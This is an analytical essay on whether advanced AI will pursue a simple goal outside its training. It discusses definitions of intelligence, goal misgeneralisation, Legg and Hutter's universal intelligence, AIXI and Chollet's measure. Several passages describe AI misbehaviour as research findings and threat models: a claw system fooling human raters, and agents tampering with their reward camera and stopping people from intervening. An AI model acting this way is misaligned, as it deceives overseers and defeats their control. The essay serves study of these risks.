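# Definitions of intelligence and the claim that advanced AI will pursue a simple goal outside its training

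## The argument from intelligence to a simple goal, and the terms it uses

One family of arguments in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI will pursue some simple goal in situations unlike any it met in training. The conclusion matters because developers train modern systems instead of writing a goal into the program. They run a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, on a task many times while an algorithm changes the numbers to raise the score. The resulting system performs well in situations like those in training, but that doesn't establish how it will behave in other situations.

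Written out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI will be highly intelligent.
2. The abilities of a highly intelligent system carry over to domains outside its training.
3. A highly intelligent system pursues some goal.
4. It pursues the same goal outside its training.
5. That goal is simple.

Conclusion: advanced AI will pursue a simple goal, and pursue it competently, outside its training.

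This argument combines five premises that different authors defend separately, and hardly anyone relies on all five equally. Without premise 2, a system might keep its goal in an unfamiliar setting but lack the skill to reach it. Without premise 4, the system might keep its skill but use it for something new, or for nothing in particular. Only premise 5 concerns what the goal is.

### Two meanings of "intelligent"

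An argument equivocates when a word changes meaning between premises. An example is "Feathers are light; what is light cannot be dark; so feathers cannot be dark." Each premise is true in a different sense of "light", but the conclusion is false.

Readers can make the same mistake with "intelligent". In one common sense, the word refers to performance on tasks. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or beat people at a broad variety of practically useful mental work, from programming to managing a company. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use the word in another sense, to refer to bringing about outcomes, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page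 of the book's online supplement, they divide the work of intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards some outcome. The stock market predicts short-term share prices, while the chess program Stockfish steers a game towards checkmate whatever its opponent tries.

Now read premise 1 in the task sense and premise 3 in the steering sense:

- Advanced AI will perform most cognitive tasks at or above human level.
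- A system that is very good at steering the world towards an outcome pursues a goal.

Test results bear on the first statement, and the second is close to true by definition. But nothing follows from the two together, because neither connects doing tasks well with steering, and a definition cannot supply that connection. If "intelligence" means doing tasks well throughout the argument, premise 3 becomes the substantial claim that anything able to do most cognitive tasks well must pursue a goal. If it means steering throughout, premise 1 is the one that needs support, because it becomes a prediction that companies will build powerful steerers, and high examination marks alone do not show that.

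Defenders do offer arguments linking intelligence to goals. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) holds that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. Because plans keep going wrong in a large world, it argues, a system can complete long tasks only if it can adapt to obstacles and is disposed to keep going. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument starting from prediction. To predict the physical world well, they argue, a system sometimes has to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change course, all of which is steering. Both are arguments for premise 3 that could turn out right or wrong.

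To support the whole argument, a single sense of "intelligent" would have to describe the systems that companies are building, imply that ability carries over to new domains, imply that the system has a goal, and narrow down what that goal is. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their own definition does not meet the last of these conditions. They call the destination of steering a free parameter; for example, two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled.

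They also deny that anyone needs a precise definition. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* they compare intelligence to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand combustion, and they use the word for capabilities rather than for any internal process. They concede in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* that there is no mature formal theory of generality, which premise 2 relies on. Ngo and colleagues consider it premature to commit to any formal definition of intelligence. The forest-fire comparison is a good reply to someone who thinks an undefined thing cannot be dangerous. It helps less with an argument in which each step draws a different consequence from the word "intelligence", because the reader needs to know that the word means the same thing in every step.

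### The warehouse robot

A system's *training distribution* is the range of situations its training examples come from, together with how often each occurs. A situation lies outside the training distribution if training included nothing of that kind, or included it too rarely to shape behaviour, such as once in ten million examples.

Suppose a company trains a robot to carry parcels to the north door of a warehouse. The robot gains a point for each parcel it takes there that is addressed to that door, loses a point for each one it takes there by mistake, and scores nothing for parcels it leaves on the belt. By coincidence, on every training day, all the parcels for the north door are red and no others are. The robot could therefore get a perfect score in training either by taking the parcels addressed to the north door or by taking the red ones.

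| Parcel | "Deliver parcels addressed to the north door" | "Deliver red parcels" | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, for the north door | deliver | deliver | yes |
| Brown, for another door | leave | leave | yes |
| Blue, for the north door | deliver | leave | no |
| Red, for another door | leave | deliver | no |

The company's score, $R$, depends on the address. A rival score, $R'$, gives and takes the same points according to colour. For every parcel in training, $R$ and $R'$ agree, whatever the robot does with it. Any way of behaving therefore earns the same total under both over any period, so more training of the same kind cannot distinguish them. They first differ on a blue parcel for the north door, where delivery earns $+1$ under $R$ and $-1$ under $R'$.

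The paper *CoinRun* (2023), named after a video game that researchers use to study this problem, gives the problem's general form. An agent behaves as a maximiser of some reward $R'$ both in its training environments and in new ones, but a maximiser of the true reward $R$ would behave the same way only in the training environments. MIRI's *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024) refers to this looseness when it calls training on behaviour an "incredibly imprecise way to specify goals".

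The scores do not determine which rule the robot learns, so this must depend on the network's *inductive biases*, the tendencies its design and training algorithm give it to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Colour may be easier for the robot to pick up than a printed address, but perhaps not if the robot reads a barcode before its camera sees the box.

### Keeping the skill, keeping the goal

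On the first day with blue parcels, the robot might fail to recognise a blue box as a box, and drop it or drive into the shelving. This is a failure of *competence generalisation*, because the robot's abilities have stopped working outside the training distribution. Alternatively, the robot might weave between the forklifts as well as ever and bring every red parcel to the north door, but leave the blue ones on the belt. Here its competence generalises, and the problem is what the robot uses it for. *Goal generalisation* refers to what the robot uses its abilities for outside the training distribution, which may differ from what the designers intended.

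Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formalised the distinction and built small video-game worlds in which to observe it. They call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs, in their definition, when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise $R'$ instead of $R$. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must have the abilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting. A robot that cannot read addresses would not meet this condition if its intended goal required reading them.

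The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Ngo and colleagues consider a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of actions and one that rates those results. Improving the predictions makes the system less clumsy, but it makes matters worse if the ratings are wrong, because the system then plans more competently towards the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent causes only accidents, whereas a capable agent with an incorrect goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

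Premise 4 is that a system pursues the same goal outside training. That goal need not be the intended one, so goal misgeneralisation is closer to an instance of the premise than a counterexample to it. If a robot delivered red parcels in training and still delivers them now, its goal has not changed, and the company was mistaken about what that goal was.

### Three meanings of "goal"

The phrase "the system's own goal" is ambiguous in a second way. "Goal" can mean the *scored objective*, the quantity that training pushes upwards, which for the robot is points for correctly addressed parcels. Every system trained in this way has a scored objective, even one that only sorts photographs, so in this sense premise 3 is easy to satisfy. The scored objective also may not match what the designers wanted. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave feedback to a system that was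 learning to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, and people rewarded it because this looked like grasping.

"Goal" can also mean a *description that fits the behaviour*. MIRI uses the word this way in *The Problem*, where an AI exhibits goal-oriented behaviour if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has human-like desires. A description can fit even if nothing inside the system corresponds to it, and several descriptions can fit at once. For example, until a blue parcel arrives, "deliver red parcels" and "deliver parcels addressed to the north door" both describe everything the robot has done.

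Lastly, a goal can be *something represented inside the system*. In the ICLR 2024 version of their paper, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) set three conditions for "planning towards internally represented goals". The system represents high-level features of its environment that it could influence, which they call outcomes. It also represents predictions about which plans would lead to which outcomes. Finally, it consistently uses both kinds of representation to choose actions that it predicts will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals. A robot would qualify if it represents the parcel at the north door, works out which route would get it there, and takes that route because of the prediction. A robot that just turns left whenever its camera detects red would not qualify, even if it delivered the same parcels. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann say it is an open question how far existing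 networks meet these conditions. Other researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its pursuing a goal.

What the premises claim depends on which meaning a writer has in mind. If "goal" in premise 4 means any description that fits the robot's behavior, "the same goal" excludes nothing. Whatever the robot does on the day of the blue parcels, someone can write a rule that covers both that day and all of training, if necessary one like "red parcels until Tuesday, blue ones after". Premise 4 does exclude something if the goal is a particular representation that continues to guide action, or if only reasonably short descriptions count.

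Confusing the scored objective with the represented goal causes a different error, which affects premise 5. A short scoring rule does not guarantee that training will produce a system with a short goal. MIRI gives the example of natural selection, whose target can be stated in a few words as the spread of an organism's genes. According to MIRI, the goals that humans ended up with are far more complex than that target and only loosely tied to it.

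### When is a goal simple?

The standard way to make "simple" exact is *Kolmogorov complexity*, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. In symbols,

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\},$$

where $x$ is the object written as a string of bits, $p$ is a program, $|p|$ is its length, and $U$ is the *reference machine*, in effect the programming language.

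A string of a trillion zeros is long but very simple, because a short program can print it. The program needs an instruction to print zeros and the number one trillion, which takes 40 bits in binary, so a few hundred bits are enough in most languages. If the string instead records a trillion coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will print it, and the best one can do is copy the string into the program. This follows from counting. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits and fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, so fewer than one string in $2^k$ has a program that saves more than $k$ bits. Fewer than one string in a million, for example, has a program that saves more than 20 bits out of the trillion.

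Changing the reference machine changes a string's complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, because a program for one machine will run on another if an interpreter is put in front of it. The constant hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a trillion bits, but it can be larger than the entire description of a goal that takes a few dozen words. For a machine whose camera reports colour directly but which has not learned to read, "deliver red parcels" is a shorter rule than one that uses addresses. The address rule is shorter in the warehouse's database, where each parcel has a field for its destination but none for its colour. So a *simple goal* is a goal with a short description relative to some language or set of concepts, and premise 5 is incomplete until its defender specifies which one. The best-known argument for premise 5, that intelligence is a form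 of compression and would compress goals along with everything else, is incomplete for the same reason.

### Who argues this way

Yudkowsky and Soares make the boldest claims of this form. In their third chapter they argue that superintelligent machines would pursue goals, and in their fourth that those goals would not be what any human intended. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* illustrates how this might happen outside training with an AI that gains power and finds that it can best fulfil its goal by drugging people so that they express happiness. The AI in this example has the same goal as before but new means of pursuing it.

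But they do not assert that the goal will be simple. They call the preferences of a mature AI "complicated, practically impossible to predict" in a passage from the book that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. They use "complicated" in its everyday sense, not as a measure defined relative to a reference machine, but it clearly counts against premise 5.

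Ngo and colleagues are more cautious. They offer hypotheses about one route to advanced AI, in which developers first train a large model to predict data and then adjust it with rewards learned from human feedback. They argue that systems built this way could come to plan towards misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with widespread human preferences about how AI should behave, and that these goals could generalise beyond the data used in the second stage. As part of their evidence, they cite InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, so it had apparently learned something broader than the task.

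They give simplicity as one possible reason for this breadth, since "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English", which adds a restriction. They also say that training has biases which favour simple goals, though not necessarily desirable ones. But they allow that a system may learn several goals, some aligned and some not, which interact in complex ways. They also describe other ways broad goals could arise, such as training directly on long and ambitious tasks. Their argument therefore does not depend on the resulting goals being simple.

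Premises 1 to 4 can all be true of a system whose goal takes a thousand pages to state. Some defenders need only those premises and a separate claim that most goals, pursued with enough ability, are bad for humans. *The problem* (2025), the LessWrong forum's copy of the MIRI text, says that the specifics of what a superintelligence would do seem impossible to predict, and that most of the goals it could have would be very bad for us. *Instrumental Convergence*, in the book's supplement, argues that an AI would prefer reliable plans and direct control "regardless of its specific goals". In both texts, the danger comes from competent pursuit of a goal, whether or not the goal is simple. Premise 5 matters to someone who wants to forecast what the goal will be.

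## Legg and Hutter: intelligence as reward earned across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and turned their common features into a formula. They define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formula measures this ability as a weighted sum of the rewards the agent earns across environments, with weights set by each environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Because this definition already involves simplicity, someone trying to derive a simple goal from the word "intelligence" might start with it.

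### Building the measure

Legg and Hutter describe an *agent*, whose intelligence is being assessed, interacting with an *environment*, which is everything the agent deals with. On each turn the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and wins both coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, always guessing "one" wins half the rounds and always guessing "none" wins a quarter. An agent that keeps count may find that the coins are biased and change its guess.

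The agent needs a way to learn what counts as success. Legg and Hutter could have built a goal into each agent, but then each agent would always have the same goal. Explaining goals in words doesn't work even with dogs, so people train them with treats, and the reward signal serves the same purpose for the agent.

In symbols, the agent $\pi$ is a function that takes the whole history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment $\mu$ is a function that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. The agent's score in one environment is the total reward it can expect:

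$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward on turn $i$.

Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never total more than 1, which avoids having to choose a single rule for how much later rewards count. That choice can change which agent is better. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 a turn from the start, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a turn. The first is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 turns, but the second is ahead by 936 to 900 after 1,000. The usual method is to shrink each later reward by a fixed factor, but someone has to choose the factor, and a factor of 0.95 stops an agent from planning much more than 20 turns ahead. With the limit on total reward, each environment has its own balance of early and late rewards.

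Next they combine the scores. They admit every such environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many, so the environments cannot all have the same weight, and for this reason the no-free-lunch theorems, which average over all problems equally, do not apply. The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that use the razor well, so they halve an environment's weight for each bit of its Kolmogorov complexity $K(\mu)$:

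$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $E$ is the set of admitted environments, and $\Upsilon$, a capital upsilon, is the agent's *universal intelligence*. An environment of five bits has a weight of 1/32, and one of ten bits, 1/1,024. Legg and Hutter use a kind of reference machine on which no program is the beginning of another. This keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1, so $\Upsilon$ lies between 0 and 1.

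### From a random agent to AIXI

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program computes Kolmogorov complexity for every input, but Legg and Hutter could still rank some agents. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. It earns something, because some environments reward any action, but it doesn't exploit even simple patterns.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, also scores very low. It can only play chess, and chess has a tiny weight in the score because its rules take many bits to describe. If someone changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but engineers would have to reprogram Deep Blue.

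A simple table learner scores higher than Deep Blue on Legg and Hutter's measure, because almost every environment has some pattern that such a learner can exploit. The learner keeps statistics on which action, taken after which observation, led to which reward. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random.

The table learner still misses easy patterns. In one environment the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one, so it needs a table that covers two turns of history. In another, which has a playground slide, the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down on the next turn for sixteen times what resting would earn on that turn. Rewards halve each turn, so over two turns climbing earns a little more than five times as much as resting, but an agent that looks just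 one reward ahead will climb only by accident.

AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the highest possible $\Upsilon$. It starts by giving each environment a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$. After every turn, it lowers the probability of environments that fit the evidence poorly and drops those that the evidence contradicts. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. This strategy maximizes $\Upsilon$ because the measure weights environments in the same way as AIXI's starting probabilities. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the equations for AIXI.

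No computer can run AIXI. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the computation that brute-force versions need would grow very rapidly for linear gains in intelligence. AIXI is also best only on average. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's self-driving car, which starts with a good deal of knowledge about Earth and would drive much better than AIXI, but would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

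### What a high score implies

Of the four things the argument for a simple goal requires of a definition, $\Upsilon$ best provides the transfer of ability to new domains. Legg and Hutter infer that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. But a high average is weak evidence that the agent does well in any particular environment. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe contributes at most $2^{-30}$ to the total, about a billionth of a point, so an agent could earn nothing there and lose no more than that. Describing a realistic warehouse, with forklifts and people in it, would surely take far more than 30 bits.

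To infer good performance in one particular complex world from a high score, we must therefore also assume that the agent succeeds elsewhere by a general method that will work in that world too. This assumption is reasonable for AIXI, because its method is known. It doesn't follow from $\Upsilon$ alone, because the definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent".

Philosophers have objected that a machine might pass for intelligent by looking up prepared answers in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, provided that it performs well. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) considered an agent that uses a table to copy AIXI's actions for the first $k$ turns of every possible history, then repeats one fixed action forever. They proved that, as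 $k$ grows, the agent's score gets arbitrarily close to AIXI's on a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less.

Suppose, for example, that each reward counts half as much as the one before, and the agent receives one of ten possible signals on each turn. A table for 20 turns then comes within a millionth of AIXI's score. The table needs more than $10^{19}$ entries, so nobody will build it, but it shows that an agent can have a nearly perfect score and still do the same thing whatever happens from turn 21 on.

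A high $\Upsilon$ therefore does not imply that the system represents a goal internally. The only goal in the measure is the objective being scored, which the environment supplies. Legg and Hutter say that in a narrow sense every agent has the same goal, to maximise reward, and that in a broad sense the goal is whatever the environment rewards. They treat reward as a general way to specify goals, but how general it is remains a technical question. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) tries to specify the conditions goals must meet to be captured by maximising a sum of rewards.

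AIXI does have a represented goal. It predicts what each course of action would lead to and chooses between them by predicted reward. But AIXI is only one of the agents with a high score, and its goal is to get reward, whatever the reward is for.

The measure is also an imperfect fit for present systems. Programming and running a company are complex environments, each with a minute weight like that of chess, so skill at them adds almost nothing to $\Upsilon$ directly. A language model that matched people at most office work might still have a modest score, or it might have a high one because of the broad learning behind its skill. We could not tell which from its performance at work alone.

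### Two guesses about the parcels

It is tempting to read the factor $2^{-K}$ as showing that intelligent agents prefer simple goals. The warehouse robot shows what the factor really does. Suppose AIXI controls the robot and has the records from training, when only the parcels for the north door were red. Suppose also that on its reference machine, once the rest of the warehouse has been described, the rule "points for red parcels" takes 10 more bits and the rule "points for parcels addressed to the north door" takes 13. Before any evidence, AIXI favours the colour rule by

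$$\frac{2^{-10}}{2^{-13}} = 2^3 = 8 \text{ to } 1.$$

Both rules predict every reward in the records equally well, so the odds remain 8 to 1 whether training lasts a day or ten years. If AIXI has ruled out everything else, the colour rule has a probability of 8/9 and the address rule 1/9.

Now a blue parcel for the north door arrives, and delivering it scores $-1$ by colour and $+1$ by address. (The points could be shifted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.) The expected result of delivering is

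$$\tfrac{8}{9}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{9}(+1) = -\tfrac{7}{9}.$$

Leaving the parcel scores 0, so if this is the last unusual parcel, AIXI leaves it. If AIXI expects more than seven further blue parcels and counts later points in full, it delivers this one. Doing so loses 7/9 of a point on average, but has a 1/9 chance of revealing that every later blue parcel is worth a point. A red parcel for another door resolves the question even faster. AIXI delivers it, expecting to gain 7/9 of a point. If the company really scores by address, AIXI loses a point and abandons the colour rule for good.

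So the 8-to-1 preference is a guess about what earns reward, and AIXI drops that guess as soon as a score contradicts it. The argument for a simple goal instead requires a robot that keeps delivering red parcels for their own sake. A simplicity bias would produce that robot only if training turned a guess about the reward into a goal and no later score corrected it. Developers often prevent later correction by freezing a network's weights before release, but nothing in the theory of AIXI implies that training turns guesses into goals.

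A reference machine with a built-in barcode reader might reverse the two lengths. The odds would then be 8 to 1 the other way, and AIXI would deliver the blue parcel. The training records give no reason to prefer either machine.

### How much depends on the reference machine

Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the machine could change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. They also noted that the order of their simple agents hardly depended on which natural machine they chose. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike studied how much the choice of machine could matter, and described their results as "entirely negative".

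The choice of machine does little harm in pure prediction. A system that predicts a sequence of bits observes each bit whether or not it guessed correctly, so it discovers its mistakes, and changing the machine changes the bound on the number of mistakes only by a constant. An acting agent, however, observes only the results of its own actions. If it starts with a false belief about an action it never tries, it may keep that belief forever.

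Leike and Hutter turned this into a construction called the *dogmatic prior*. Pick any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish, and call it $\pi$. Now imagine an environment $\nu$ that behaves just like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments, $\xi$, for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. At the first departure from $\pi$, it pays nothing for the rest of time. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The new mixture of beliefs is

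$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. While AIXI obeys $\pi$, everything it sees is equally likely under $\nu$ and under $\xi$, so no amount of experience reduces its fear of hell. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/1,000, AIXI expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward from any departure, and it conforms as long as it expects more than that from obeying.

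AIXI with such a prior can do worse than chance. In a game that rewards correctly predicted bits, it can get only one bit in three right, while tossing a coin would get half. One corollary is that an AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can have an $\Upsilon$ score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine defines the scale. Another is that any policy a computer could follow, including "do nothing", is close to maximally intelligent by the $\Upsilon$ that some machine defines.

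Leike and Hutter also built an *indifference prior* for an agent with a limited lifetime. The machine scrambles the agent's actions with a key it reads from the start of its program. Every key has the same weight, so no action has better prospects than any other, and every policy is optimal. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

A defender could reply that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they should be considered unnatural, and hope that the constructions will guide a search for a natural machine. The search has not gone well so far. Markus Müller looked for one by studying how easily universal machines simulate one another, but found that the long-run distribution he needed does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines that can run each other's programs with a short interpreter. But with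 $\varepsilon$ at 1/1,000, a ten-bit interpreter is enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one. In the other direction, the interpreter's length depends mostly on the length of the descriptions of the ordinary machine and the policy, so a simple dogma adds little. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also points out that someone still has to choose the machine from which to measure.

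Another option is to make the agent explore more, as Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does. In every computable environment, the average gap between BayesExp's value and the best value it could still achieve shrinks towards zero, whichever machine is used. But BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. An agent can even meet the same standard by walking into a trap, because once it is inside, no available action would earn it more reward.

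These results show that no general theorem will guarantee agreement between reference machines. Legg and Hutter may still be right that sensible machines don't disagree much about sensible agents, since the results don't show otherwise. A claim that an AI has a high $\Upsilon$ is incomplete without a reference machine, just as a claim that its goal is simple is incomplete without a language. The AI researcher François Chollet rejects universal scales and measures intelligence relative to a chosen range of tasks.

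### Agents that take control of their reward

Legg and Hutter noted that their framework would become meaningless if the agent had complete control over its rewards, because the perfect agent would just give itself the maximum all the time. They compared this to people taking drugs. In theory, they could prevent the problem by making the reward part of the environment. In a physical machine, though, a sensor and some wiring produce the reward, and a capable agent might be able to tamper with them.

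This possibility leads to the best argument from universal AI to a simple goal, which Cohen, Hutter and Osborne make in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Michael Cohen explains its thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The agent must learn which actions make the number go up.

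Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may be the number on the box or the number that reaches it through the camera. The agent can test them by holding a card marked "1" in front of the lens while the box shows 0.4. If its reward jumps to 1, the box hypothesis is false. No observation could refute the camera hypothesis, because it correctly describes how the agent receives its reward. The colour rule in the warehouse was a mistake that further scores would correct, whereas here further scores only confirm that the camera matters.

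An agent that tries to maximize its long-run reward now has a reason to keep the card in place and stop people from removing it. Cohen and his co-authors write in The Decoder, a technology news site, that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

This argument identifies a particular goal, which the definition of $\Upsilon$ does not. Whether the designers wanted parcels delivered or diseases cured, the agent ends up protecting a high number on its own input, a goal with a short description in terms of the agent's signals. The argument also depends less on the reference machine. The hypothesis about the camera only has to be probable enough to be worth testing, even if it is not the simpler of the two, and a small probability is enough when a long future is at stake. A dogmatic prior could still prevent the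 test if it convinced the agent that touching the camera leads to hell.

The argument depends on six assumptions. Current language-model agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out tasks in many steps, probably meet only some of them.

| What the argument assumes | Present language-model agents |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person | Plausibly met in software and text, less clearly in physical settings |
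| It plans rationally for future reward and knows when an experiment is worth its cost | Not established, because training with rewards does not show that a system plans to get them |
| It has no strong bias against the hypothesis that the reward is the signal it receives | Unknown; learning from human writing may favour what people meant |
| Testing the two hypotheses against each other is cheap | Possible in training, but usually not after release, when no reward arrives |
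| Its possible actions are varied enough to include some way of controlling the reward | Partly met by agents that can run code and use the internet |
| It can outplay less capable agents, such as people who try to stop it, if winning is possible | Not established outside particular contests |

*Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a Towards AI commentary on the paper, makes a similar point about actions. A system with only a few permitted moves does not meet the assumption, but internet access gives a system many complex moves.

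The assumption about planning for reward matters most. In the podcast, Cohen says ChatGPT learned to predict text and also to do well by a reward signal, and he notes that users cannot enter rewards during use. The developers provided them in training. A released chatbot therefore receives no reward signal that it could seize, and to pursue reward it would have to care about a signal it no longer gets. The hosts also raise the objection that trained systems may not aim at reward at all, even if reward shaped them.

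During training, however, the system does receive rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a 1954 experiment in which researchers wired an electrode into the pleasure centre of rats' brains. It argues that, since people can easily see how such shortcuts raise reward, there is no principled reason why an advanced learning system could not find them too. It also considers designs that remove the incentive, including one in which the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function and so gains nothing by replacing that function with one that gives higher rewards. The agent might still gain by giving its current function false inputs, for example by placing a card in front of a camera.

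Cohen and colleagues discuss five other ways to avoid the problem, and have concerns about each. A developer could make the agent care only about rewards in the near future, or have it imitate people. The agent could also choose at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one (*quantilization*), avoid risks, or infer what people want from their behaviour. Most of these approaches would give up some of the long-range planning that makes the ideal agent so capable, or stop it from maximising a reward signal.

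### Universal agents with other values, inside the world

More recent theory shows that an agent like AIXI doesn't need reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to *utility functions*, which assign a value to each possible history of actions and observations. It proves that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function (roughly, one where events matter less and less the further in the future they are). AIXI's way of learning and planning can therefore serve a very wide range of goals, simple or complicated, which counts against inferring any particular goal from the framework. The problem of the camera remains, because these utilities still depend on what the agent observes, and false observations might score well.

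A second line of work concerns whether the agent is part of its environment. AIXI interacts with its environment from outside, like someone playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts this with an agent made of the same stuff as its surroundings. AIXI can reason about the camera and the card because they are part of the environment. It cannot reason properly about something that overwrites its own program, because it assumes that nothing in the environment will change its policy. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct fix, in which the agent treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this fails, and the paper aims to define the failures precisely.

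*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory for agents whose environment contains other agents, some of which may follow similar policies. It doesn't cover cases where an agent or its environment changes the agent's policy. An advanced agent that could access its own reward mechanism might well be able to access the rest of its program too, and there is not yet a settled theory of what an ideal agent would do in that situation.

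## Chollet: intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill alone does not show how well a system copes with anything new, because developers can produce as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program may play well because its programmers built in their own knowledge. Chollet would therefore give almost no credit to an agent whose builders wrote every answer into a table beforehand, while Legg and Hutter would give it full credit for its rewards.

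Chollet measures efficiency in learning new skills over a chosen range of tasks, because he thinks even human intelligence is specialised. People can find close to the shortest route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are good at two-dimensional puzzles, worse at three-dimensional ones, and almost unable to solve four-dimensional ones. Chollet concludes that a measure of general AI should use tasks that matter to humans.

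### A system that writes programs

In Chollet's set-up, a *task* produces situations and scores the responses to them. Chess is a task, and each board position is a situation. An *intelligent system* learns from the task and generates a *skill program*, which responds to the situations. If an algorithm trains a neural network to play chess, the algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program.

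During training, the system writes a program, the program responds to a situation, and the system uses the feedback to update itself before writing the next program. During evaluation, the last program responds to new situations without the system. The program's *skill* is the total score it would get on average in evaluation. The system's *scope* is the set of tasks that it can learn to do well enough and that have some value to whoever is measuring.

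The other terms compare the lengths of programs. Let $H(a)$ be the Kolmogorov complexity of $a$, and $H(a \mid b)$ the length of the shortest program that produces $a$ when it can use $b$ for free. Let $S$ be the shortest program with the required skill in evaluation, $S_0$ the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and $M$ the intelligent system before training starts. Then:

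$$G = \frac{H(S \mid S_0, M)}{H(S)}, \qquad P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid M)}{H(S)}.$$

$G$ is the *generalisation difficulty*, the share of $S$ that someone would still have to write if they already had $S_0$ and the untrained system. (Chollet describes this as the share that $S_0$ and $M$ explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.) $P$ measures the system's *priors*, the share of $S$ it has from the start. Knowledge irrelevant to the task adds almost nothing to $P$.

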